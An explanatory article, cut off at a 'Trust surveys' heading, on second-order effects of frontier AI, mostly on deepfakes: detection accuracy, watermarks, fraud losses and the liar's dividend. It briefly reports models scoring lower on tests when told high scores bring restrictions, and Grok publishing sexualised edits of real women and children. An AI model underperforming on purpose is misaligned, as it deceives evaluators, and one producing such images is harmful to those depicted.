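# Second-order risks of frontier AI: effects on trust, cybersecurity, control of model weights and competitiveness

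## What does it mean to say that AI advances have second-order effects?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, whereas most older AI programs did one job each. The direct effects of frontier AI come from using it for tasks such as drafting a contract, finding a bug in a program or copying a stranger's voice. A second-order effect is a change in behaviour, institutions or markets that follows from a direct effect. For example, if enough criminals copy voices, banks may stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and even customers who were never targeted by fraudsters will have to prove who they are some other way.

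In 2026, people commonly claim that AI advances have second-order effects on four things societies rely on: trust in recordings, secure software, the ability to withhold dangerous capabilities, and fair terms of competition. They also claim that these effects reinforce one another.

### The claim and its terms

In *Safety Is Falling Behind Frontier AI Capabilities*, a short article on the website of his firm, Disaster Avoidance Experts, the AI consultant Gleb Tsipursky wrote that progress in AI brings "compounding second-order effects". He said that deepfakes strain trust, agents strain security, open weights strain containment, and uneven adoption strains competitiveness. He added that human performance is also under strain, because people who lean on AI may lose skill and judgement. He presented this as the message of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a long survey of the evidence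 that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February.

A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, image or video that passes for a recording of a real person or event. The term covers a cloned voice on the telephone but not a fraudulent email written by an AI system, however convincing. Making a deepfake doesn't require a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the tools are free or cheap and require no technical skill. Limits on only the newest models would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

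An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. While a chatbot only drafts an email, an agent can also look up the address, send the email, read the reply and act on it. The agent is typically an ordinary model running in a loop. Developers wrap the model in software that gives it a memory, a browser or control of a computer, and that returns the result of each step to the model before it chooses the next one. This matters for security because a person has fewer chances to catch an error or a trick before it does damage.

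A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts billions of these weights to improve the model's outputs. Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta did with Llama 4. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access through a service that it runs and can monitor, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. "Open-weight" implies less than "open source", since most developers who release weights don't release their training code and data. Containment means keeping a model's weights or capabilities out of unauthorised hands, and a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

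### What the International AI Safety Report does and does not claim

The Report belongs to a series commissioned by the governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England. The first edition came out in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the second, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing. According to the Report, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and they recommend no policies. More than 100 experts contributed, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

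The second edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the first edition covered. It also draws on evidence published before December 2025, and AI capabilities change a lot within a year. At that point, the best agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert about half an hour four times out of five. The length of such tasks had been doubling roughly every seven months, or more than tripling each year. Statements that something had not yet happened, such as that there was no confirmed theft of a model's weights, go out of date soonest.

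Part of Tsipursky's summary matches what Bengio said in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's press release for the launch. Bengio called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to implement effective safeguards "a critical challenge", which is close to Tsipursky's title.

Bengio and colleagues never argue that the four strains compound, meaning that two effects together do more than the sum of what each does alone. In their chapter on open-weight models, they warn that small increases in risk from successive releases "can compound over time", but there they mean that one kind of risk accumulates, like interest in a bank account. This does not require one strain to worsen another, as it would if deepfakes made software less secure. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 5 per cent over the level before it, the total would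 end up 63 per cent higher, though no single release looked alarming.

Other passages come closer. Attackers can run a capable open-weight model on their own machines, where no company can see the misuse and stop it, and this connects containment to security. Misuse and malfunctions "can erode trust and impede adoption", which connects trust to uptake, though this is trust in AI systems, not in recordings. There is also a general remark that weakness in one domain may create or worsen weakness in another, illustrated by Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights stayed late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. This is a good example of a cascade, but it doesn't involve AI. Bengio and colleagues also consider whether losses of individual autonomy could add up across economic and political systems until they cross some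 threshold, but they call the possibility "highly speculative".

The Report offers some support for the claim, including a few links between pairs of effects, most of them qualified with "can" or "may". Tsipursky goes further by concluding that four strains compound. He may be right, but that conclusion does not have the backing of a hundred experts.

### Why second-order effects are harder to measure

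Tsipursky opens his article with a synthetic voice that calls a parent in a moment of panic. If the parent sends money, that is a direct effect, with a date, a victim and an amount. The second-order effect would be that, over the next few years, people in general stop believing what they hear on the telephone. This may well matter more, since it affects everyone who makes an honest call, but it is much harder to establish.

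Second-order effects are hard to trace to AI, partly because habits change months or years after the frauds that prompted them, and by then the technology has changed as well. A bigger problem is that distrust of the telephone has many possible causes, including junk calls, old-fashioned scams and the move to text messages. Bengio and colleagues face the same difficulty with cyberattacks, because a rise in recorded attacks could reflect help from AI or better detection.

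Second-order effects are also hard to measure because there is usually no comparison group. To learn whether an AI system helps people do something dangerous, researchers can run an uplift study, in which some participants get the system, others get only the internet, and the researchers compare how well each group does on a harmless stand-in task. They can't expose half a country to deepfakes and shield the other half. Sometimes a rough substitute exists. Labour economists compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, but even there the findings differ. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, while several others found fewer early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. It is hard to think of a substitute even that good for studying trust in telephone calls.

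The direct effect is often poorly counted too. Bengio and colleagues take most of their evidence on harm from AI-generated content from databases of reported incidents. Some victims are too embarrassed to report what happened, which lowers the count, and growing press interest in AI probably raises it. Any estimate of a second-order effect based on such a count will include the same errors.

### Four grades of evidence

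Bengio and colleagues describe their evidence as uneven, with solid data for some risks and laboratory studies, modelling or theory for others. A slightly finer scale helps distinguish claims that look alike. All the examples below are theirs.

| Grade | What the claim rests on | Example | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Incidents or statistics | Company executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters who used cloned voices or deepfakes | Weak on causes; many cases go unreported |
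| Experimental | A controlled study with people or working systems | Listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases | People may behave differently outside the study |
| Inferred | A test of what a model can do | OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, so it might help someone make a weapon | Ability in a test may not carry over to practice |
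| Argued | Reasoning, without data on the effect itself | AI-generated manipulation could erode public trust in information | Plausible stories are easy to write |

This order only roughly reflects the strength of the evidence. An observed trend shows that something is happening but may not show why. A good experiment can establish the cause, though perhaps only under conditions that nobody meets in daily life. Evidence in the inferred grade can overstate or understate what models can do. Models often do better in tests than in real work, but they have also become better at recognising tests. In some experiments, they scored lower than they could have when told that a high score would bring restrictions, so tests might miss a dangerous ability.

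The cloned voice shows how the grades apply to a chain of claims. The claim that a clone can pass for the real speaker is experimental. The claim that criminals use clones to steal money is observed, though nobody knows how often it happens. The claim that people therefore stop trusting telephone calls is only argued, on the evidence in the Report. Bengio and colleagues write that manipulative AI content "could erode public trust in information systems" but offer no measurement of it. A chain of causes is only as well supported as its weakest step, so the second-order claim gets the lowest grade even though the earlier steps are sound. It could still be true, and the low grade may only mean that nobody has run the study yet.

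### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do while much of the evidence is still low-grade. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its effects accumulates, so policymakers who act early may lock in measures that prove useless or harmful, while those who wait may leave society exposed.

Rules based on computing power are an example of the first danger. Some governments decide which models need extra safety measures by how much computation went into training them. This was a sensible proxy when bigger training runs were the main way to improve models, but developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. A threshold based only on training computation may now miss models that regulators would want to cover.

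The second danger is clearest when a step cannot be undone. If a government waits for proof that an open-weight model causes serious harm, people around the world will already have copies on their own machines by the time it has that proof. Second-order effects pose a milder version of the same problem, because evidence that habits or institutions are changing can only appear once the change is under way.

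The dilemma is sharper for some decisions than for others. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with additional safeguards against biological or chemical misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic said they lacked definitive evidence that their models had crossed the relevant danger threshold, but they acted because they could not rule it out. If they were wrong, their models would refuse some legitimate questions, and a company can loosen an overly strict filter within weeks. Acting on an inferred risk is easy to defend when the measure does little harm and is easy to reverse. A ban on publishing model weights would harm researchers and small firms far more, so a government would need better evidence than a test score to impose one.

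## How convincing are deepfakes, and what direct harm do they do?

If deepfakes weaken trust in recordings, they presumably do so by fooling or hurting people. Researchers have measured fairly well how often people are fooled, but they have much poorer counts of the harm, especially from sexual images.

### How people make them

Most image generators use a method called diffusion. In training, a developer adds random noise to millions of pictures and teaches a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a written description. Video generators do much the same for a whole clip, so that a face stays the same from one frame to the next. Because a clip contains too many pixels to handle directly, these generators usually work on a compressed version. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025)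 describes one such model, LTX-Video, which compresses the footage 192-fold and can produce five seconds of low-resolution video in two seconds on a single data-centre chip.

Many voice generators predict speech much as a language model predicts words. Software turns recorded speech into a string of codes, and a model learns to predict the next code. Given a sample of someone's voice and a new text, the model generates speech of that text in the same voice. Other programs change a recording of one person so that it sounds like another.

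Deepfake tools now need very little material. Early face-swapping programs typically needed hundreds of pictures of the target, but an image-to-video model can animate a single photograph. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned voices using the commercial service ElevenLabs and about four minutes of speech per person, which is no more than anyone who has given a talk online has already supplied.

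Deepfakes are also cheap to make. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used three freely downloadable models to make clips of people speaking. Each clip took between 3 and 33 minutes to generate on one high-end chip. If such a chip rents for $4 an hour, a clip costs between 20 cents and $2.20. Adding sound has also become easier. Google's Veo 3, released in 2025, generates speech and matching lip movements together with the picture.

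### How well people detect them

Older evidence suggests that people are little better than chance at detecting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) gives the overall accuracy across those papers as 55.5 per cent, where guessing would score 50. For still faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found an accuracy of 56.1 per cent, rising to 62.2 per cent in experiments that tried to improve people's performance. Diel and colleagues searched the literature in 2024, so their average does not cover the generators of 2025 and 2026.

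Several newer studies cover recent systems. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged clips from 138 voice systems and learned the right answer after each one. Lavan and colleagues played 40 real voices and 40 clones to 50 British residents. Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones Study Finds* gives the percentages from that study. Two other studies tested video with the sound removed. Shykula and colleagues showed about 118 volunteers, mostly technical students, five-second clips of people speaking. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people a mixture of film, historical and nature scenes.

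| Material | Study | Fakes that people called fake | Genuine items that people called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices from 138 systems | Müller and Choong | 71% | 36% |
| Voice clones | Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 38% |
| Video of people speaking | Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 24% |
| Scenes made from a text prompt | Sarfraz and colleagues | 43% | 36% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how well people can tell fakes from genuine items. Someone who can't tell the difference will call both fake equally often, at a rate that depends on how suspicious they are. Shykula and colleagues describe detection of their fakes as barely above chance, but participants who were equally suspicious and only guessing would have caught just 24 per cent, so people were picking up on something. The exception was LTX 2.3, a free model, working from a photograph. Viewers caught 25 per cent of its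 clips and called about the same share of real ones fake. The gap is also tiny for Lavan's voice clones and small for the text-to-video scenes, though the text-to-video result is based on six clips from one generator.

The best evidence that deepfakes have become more realistic comes from a comparison within the same sessions. Shykula and colleagues mixed in fakes from an earlier collection, Celeb-DF++, which consists of swapped and animated faces. Participants caught 74.5 per cent of these older fakes, and they recognised genuine videos about equally well in both sets.

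Results for still images vary more. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people on the kind of photograph used in consumer disputes, such as a cracked screen or spoiled food. Accuracy was 64.8 per cent overall and about 50 per cent on images from the two strongest generators. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found 54 per cent accuracy among 165 people looking at deliberately difficult images. But *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found 85.2 per cent accuracy among 1,664 people judging portraits from mid-2025 models.

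Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers chose the pictures. Two-thirds of Kim and Kim's pool was AI-generated, so a participant who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67 per cent. The average score of 85 per cent is still good, and gives reason to doubt that people are helpless against every kind of fake. But accuracy fell steeply with age, dropping 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones, or about 24 points over 40 years.

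It is unclear whether people detect deepfakes better or worse outside the laboratory. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that listening tests overestimate people's ability because they study detection without the other cues of everyday speech. Participants also know that some items are fake, while a parent answering the telephone has no such warning. Tests that use muted video could instead underestimate people's ability, because muting removes any mismatch between voice and lips, which may be the easiest flaw to notice.

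### Why automatic detectors do worse in use

Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect ranking gives 100. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors that scored between 76 and 94 per cent on Celeb-DF++. On clips from newer generators, the same detectors scored between 44 and 70 per cent.

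Much of this drop comes from old training data. All nine detectors were trained on a collection of face manipulations published in 2019. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, its score on videos from Grok Imagine, a commercial generator, rose from 66.5 to 96.8. But its score on Kling, another commercial generator, fell slightly, and training on clips from a different model lowered its average score. Detector owners have to keep retraining without knowing which new examples will help.

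Reposting can also make deepfakes harder to detect. Social media platforms compress uploaded videos, which discards fine detail. Some detectors depend on that detail because generators leave faint statistical traces in it. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, found that one detector's AUC fell from 93 to near 50 within five rounds of compression. They then tested 18 detectors on 10,000 compressed videos. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent of the genuine videos, the best detector caught 14 per cent of the fakes. This was a harsh test, since 60 per cent of the videos had gone through at least five rounds of compression. Detection may be easier for a platform that checks a clip when it is first uploaded.

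High laboratory scores can also be partly spurious. Liu and colleagues point out that in some older collections, the real and generated videos differ in frame rate or file format, so a detector can score well by learning that difference. Scores above 97 per cent on such collections are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would identify fakes in circulation.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. One detector averaged 95 per cent on eight other collections but 61 per cent on this one. General-purpose AI models did better, led by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 79 per cent, partly because they could draw on knowledge of events. One of them judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake because the real sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge does not help with a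 photograph of a cracked screen. In the study by Tan and colleagues, four somewhat older general-purpose models detected on average only 6 per cent of the fakes from the strongest Google generator, although they never labelled a genuine photograph as fake.

Commercial detectors have an edge over public ones, but it may not be large. On images shared on social media in 2024, the best commercial product reached 82 per cent accuracy, while Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, reached 81 per cent by better tuning a simple public method. Voice detection looks more promising. Müller and Choong's own detector was 94.5 per cent accurate, well ahead of their human players, though they warn that voice detectors generalise poorly to fakes from unfamiliar systems.

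### Why a good detector still fails at scale

Even if a detector kept its laboratory accuracy on a large platform, most of the clips it flagged could be genuine, because fakes are a small share of the total. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 clips is fake and that the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of fake clips and 95 per cent of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 clips, it would flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine clips, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged clips would be fake.

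Catching more fakes would hardly change this. The false-alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent before even half the flagged clips were fake. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of genuine photographs and caught 60 per cent of fakes. At those rates, about 4 per cent of the flags would be correct.

By the same arithmetic, a flagged item is much more likely to be fake where there is already reason for suspicion. If 1 in 5 disputed exhibits in a court were fake, 83 per cent of those flagged by the 95 per cent detector would be fake. Detectors are therefore more useful to an investigator with a particular doubtful recording than to a platform that wants to remove fakes automatically.

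### Watermarks and provenance records

Generators leave some traces by accident, but a developer can also add an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that matching software can find. A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or altered the file, but a missing one proves very little. The file may come from a tool that adds no watermark, or someone may have damaged the pattern by editing the file heavily or running it through another generator. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually leave the watermark out.

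A provenance record is a verifiable account of where a file came from and how people edited it. The main standard is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches the record to the file and signs it cryptographically. The signature proves which device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, since someone can point a signing camera at a screen. The record is also easy to lose, because screenshots don't include it and some services strip hidden data from uploaded files. Liu and colleagues removed such data from all 10,000 of their videos as a routine step.

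Large companies use both methods, but coverage is patchy. Google puts its SynthID watermark in Veo's output and said in late 2025 that it had marked more than 20 billion items across its products. OpenAI and Adobe attach Content Credentials to images from their generators, and Leica, Sony and Nikon sell some cameras that sign photographs. A mark that survives helps only if somebody checks it and tells the viewer. Liu and colleagues note that platforms treat AI-generated content inconsistently.

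Watermarks have already helped fact-checkers, and Yu and colleagues used fact-checkers' findings to confirm that some of the images they studied were fake. Tan and colleagues want courts to combine provenance records with trained reviewers and AI screening, which seems sensible because people and models make such different mistakes. These measures do little to help the victim of a cloned voice on the telephone, who has no file to inspect.

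### Fraud by impersonation

The best official count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints from the public that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Total losses to online crime were nearly $21 billion, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so the AI-related share was about 4 per cent.

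| Type of scam | AI-related losses in 2025 | All losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment) | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million |

These figures cover more than deepfakes. IC3's "AI related" label includes scams in which a chatbot writes the messages as well as those that use a cloned voice. The scam that most clearly depends on cloning is the "distress" call, in which a relative seems to be in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to it. Investment scams do use fake videos of celebrities and executives, but the FBI doesn't separate those from scams that use only AI-written text. Recorded losses to deepfakes therefore lie somewhere between $5 million and $893 million, a range too wide to be a useful estimate.

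The true losses are probably higher, since many victims never complain and others don't realise that the scammer used AI. The FBI infers the second point from the gap between the two figures for investment scams. But the gap would also exist if most of those scams didn't use AI, so we can't use it to work out how many cases are missing.

A few large cases can also dominate the totals. Müller and Choong mention a theft in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. That loss, made public in 2024, is close to the total American businesses reported losing to AI-related email compromise in 2025. The FBI also describes applicants who use fake voices in job interviews, generally to get into a company's network.

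The FBI published AI-related losses for the first time in this report, so there is no earlier total for comparison. The dramatic growth rates that security companies publish deserve little weight. A firm that blocked three deepfakes one year and 60 the next can advertise growth of 1,900 per cent, even if the increase came from new customers or better software. Its customers are also not a random sample of possible victims, and it sells protection against deepfakes. There is some reason to distrust vendors' other numbers too. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that an independent test of detectors on deepfakes in circulation found accuracy markedly below what vendors advertised.

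### Non-consensual intimate images

Sexual deepfakes do a different kind of harm. A fake nude picture can humiliate a person even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Better detectors and watermarks may help identify the tool or the culprit, but they don't undo the harm.

No count of fake sexual images is comparable to the FBI's fraud figures. Bengio and colleagues say that the harm is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. In 2025 the FBI received 1,764 AI-related complaints of extortion and 214 of crimes against children. It doesn't say how many involved fake sexual images, though it names sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images, as one cause of rising online crime against minors. The 214 complaints about children involved $9,866 in reported losses, so they would rank near the bottom by money lost.

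The case that did most to prompt regulators to act began at the end of 2025. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that the women or others had posted, and Grok published the results as replies. Some of the pictures showed children. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X, and the European Commission opened its own later that month. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

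Grok was a closed system, so regulators knew whom to pursue and xAI could change the product within days. Images that users have already saved are harder to deal with. The United States has concentrated on distribution. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

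## Do deepfakes make people distrust genuine evidence?

A deepfake can hurt the person it depicts and anyone it fools. It may also hurt people who hold a genuine recording, if others stop believing such recordings. People might come to doubt all media once they know how easily software can fake it, or someone caught on tape might exploit that doubt. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording or report as fake.

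General doubt makes it easier to believe a false claim that a genuine recording is fake, but either effect can occur alone. A parent may distrust every unfamiliar call even if nobody has lied about a recording. A politician's supporters may accept an absurd denial because they want to stay loyal, without thinking about deepfakes at all.

### How much a video should count for

Some loss of trust is reasonable, and a made-up example shows how much. Suppose 10 per cent of rumours that a mayor took a bribe are true. A video of the bribe turns up for 50 per cent of the true rumours and for 0.1 per cent of the false ones, where any video must be a fake.

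Out of 10,000 such rumours, 1,000 are true and produce 500 genuine videos. The other 9,000 are false and produce 9 fakes. Someone who sees one of these 509 videos should therefore be about 98 per cent confident that the bribe happened. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

Now suppose fakes become easy to make, so that a false rumour produces a video with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. There are still 500 genuine videos, but there are now 900 fakes. The viewer's confidence should drop to 500 in 1,400, or 36 per cent.

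A viewer whose confidence drops from 98 to 36 per cent is being properly cautious, and staying at 98 would be gullible. But she is still worse off, because a video that would once have nearly settled the matter now leaves it open. Lessons in media literacy can't fix this, because her reasoning is already correct and what she needs is better evidence.

If fakes were still rare but alarming headlines had convinced her that they were common, she would have a different problem. She would believe genuine videos 36 per cent of the time when she should believe them 98 per cent of the time, and accurate information about the number of fakes would help her. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, suggests that people might also become too distrustful because constant vigilance is tiring and can lead them to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise (Walker, 2026,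 *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*).

A detector could give viewers better evidence. Suppose it checks 500 genuine videos and 900 fakes, catching 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the genuine videos. Then 475 genuine videos and 90 fakes pass, so a viewer can be 84 per cent confident that a video that passes is genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the remaining uncertainty, here 16 per cent. On this definition, the dividend is the doubt that a guilty person can reasonably appeal to.

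Cryptographic signatures would remove the dividend for signed recordings but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, increase it for unsigned ones. In the same example without the detector, suppose that 400 of the 500 genuine videos carry a signature that nobody can forge. That leaves 100 genuine videos and 900 fakes unsigned, so the viewer's confidence in an unsigned video is 10 per cent, the same as before she saw any video, and she learns nothing from watching it. A bystander who filmed a real crime with an old phone that cannot sign recordings might therefore not be believed.

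The example also suggests that a denial should hardly matter. An innocent mayor would call the video fake, but a guilty one probably would too, so a careful viewer learns little from the denial. How much she doubts the video should depend on how many fakes are in circulation. If denials do sway people, it may be because they remind them that fakes exist, or because they appeal to something other than evidence.

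### Experiments on general doubt

An early experiment in 2020 used a BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump before the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that it is fake. The researchers randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch the full video or one of two short clips that left out the reveal. They then asked participants whether Obama had ever used the insult.

The clips fooled about as many people as the full video, which revealed the deepfake. In all three groups, between 15 and 17 per cent thought Obama had said the words. But 35 to 37 per cent of those who saw a clip answered "I don't know", compared with 28 per cent of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media.

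This experiment is good evidence that deepfakes can cause uncertainty, but weaker evidence that they reduce trust. The estimated effect on trust through uncertainty was about 0.015 points on a four-step scale, and the researchers found no effect by any other route. They randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty, so some other difference between sure and unsure participants could explain the lower trust. Everyone also saw some kind of deepfake, so the reveal may have raised trust among one group instead of the clips lowering it among the others.

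*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) is more useful here because it included genuine videos. In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in Britain, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. Some of the specific warnings were false because the video was genuine.

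The table gives the share of participants in the last two experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Official and the bribe | Vegan and the burger |
|---|---|---|
| Real video, no warning | 90% | 83% |
| Real video, general warning | 82% | not tested |
| Real video, false label calling it a deepfake | 66% | 79% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 86% | 88% |
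| Deepfake, general warning | 63% | not tested |
| Deepfake, correct label | 47% | 56% |
| Video with the incriminating words drowned out | 10% | not tested |

The general warning made the real video less persuasive. The average rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Yet participants who received the warning were not significantly more likely to say that the video was fake. They seem to have given it less weight without deciding that anything was wrong with it, which is close to what people mean by general doubt.

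The same warning reduced the deepfake's average rating by more, from 2.14 to 0.73. If that difference is real, the warning helped people tell the two apart, though it also reduced trust in the genuine video. But with only about 40 people in each group, Clark and Lewandowsky could not establish that warnings affected real and fake videos differently. They recommend against general warnings, which seems a little strong on this evidence. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants also tested AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that voters became more distrustful of the content. A warning is useful only if it reduces trust in fakes more than in real videos, so an average over both can't show whether the disclaimers helped.

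### Fakes that still work after a warning

The bottom half of the table suggests the opposite problem, that people trust fake videos too much. About half the participants relied on a video after a clear warning that it was a deepfake. In the first experiment the figure was 53 per cent, and about the same among those who said they believed the warning. This is evidence against the idea that deepfakes make people distrust everything, because people who did would also distrust a video labelled as fake.

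The participants knew that the official was an invented character, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have treated the video as part of the story, as cinema-goers do when they judge a murderer in a film. But other recent studies have produced similar results. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully reverse the loss. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, from August 2026, used a fake video of a witness accusing someone else of a crime. Giving viewers further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the deepfake warning more effective.

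This persistence may have little to do with video, since people have long found it hard to disregard a vivid accusation. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared home-made deepfakes of political scandals with the same stories as text or synthetic audio, using 443 participants. The deepfakes created false memories and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20 per cent, but they were not consistently more effective than text.

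### When politicians cry fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test of the liar's dividend, a set of five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

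When the evidence was text, politicians who used the first version of the lie gained 0.17 standard deviations of support compared with those who stayed silent, and those who used the second gained 0.21. An effect of 0.2 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of support to about the 58th. In the first experiment, the share of participants unwilling to support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. The lie also reduced opposition among supporters of the other party.

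Falsely dismissing real evidence as fake mostly failed when the evidence was video. Two of the experiments included video, each with both versions of the lie, and only one of the four tests found a gain for the politician. That gain was 0.14 standard deviations, from blaming opponents, in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. The difference between text and video may partly reflect the wording. Politicians caught on video had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, which is more specific than saying a report is untrue.

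These results suggest that the liar's dividend is real but depends less on deepfakes than its name implies. A politician who calls a newspaper report fake doesn't need AI to make the claim plausible. Schiff and colleagues also compared this claim with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Calling the report fake did better by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. Politicians may therefore get most of the benefit just by denying the story.

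The false denial did not reduce general trust in the media compared with saying nothing, so a single one doesn't seem to add to wider doubt. Repeated denials over several years might, but Schiff and colleagues did not test that. Their early experiments found no significant effect on whether people believed the scandal, but in the last one, which used a clearer question, the share who thought the politician had made the remarks fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent.

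The reassuring finding that denials have little effect against video is also the one most likely to be out of date. The data end in November 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22 to 8 per cent in under two years. By the reasoning in the mayor example, denials of video should become more believable as fakes become more common. Testing this would require repeating the experiments with today's viewers.

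In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, the share of people who relied on the genuine bribe video fell from 90 to 66 per cent when a false warning, apparently from the platform, labelled it a deepfake. In the vegan experiment, the share fell only from 83 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance. If false labels really do discredit genuine videos more than politicians' denials do, the reason may be that a platform has no obvious motive to lie. A guilty person might therefore gain more by getting a platform or a fact-checker to mislabel a video than by issuing a denial.

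Real cases are harder to interpret than experiments. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares public reactions to two posts in Sudan. One contained a deepfake. In the other, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said a recording of his voice was made with AI. Reactions to Ardol's post showed less trust and more uncertainty. But some people were mocking him, and one wrote that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake his voice. At least part of the distrust was aimed at his denial, so it's unclear whether the denial helped him.

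### Trust surveys

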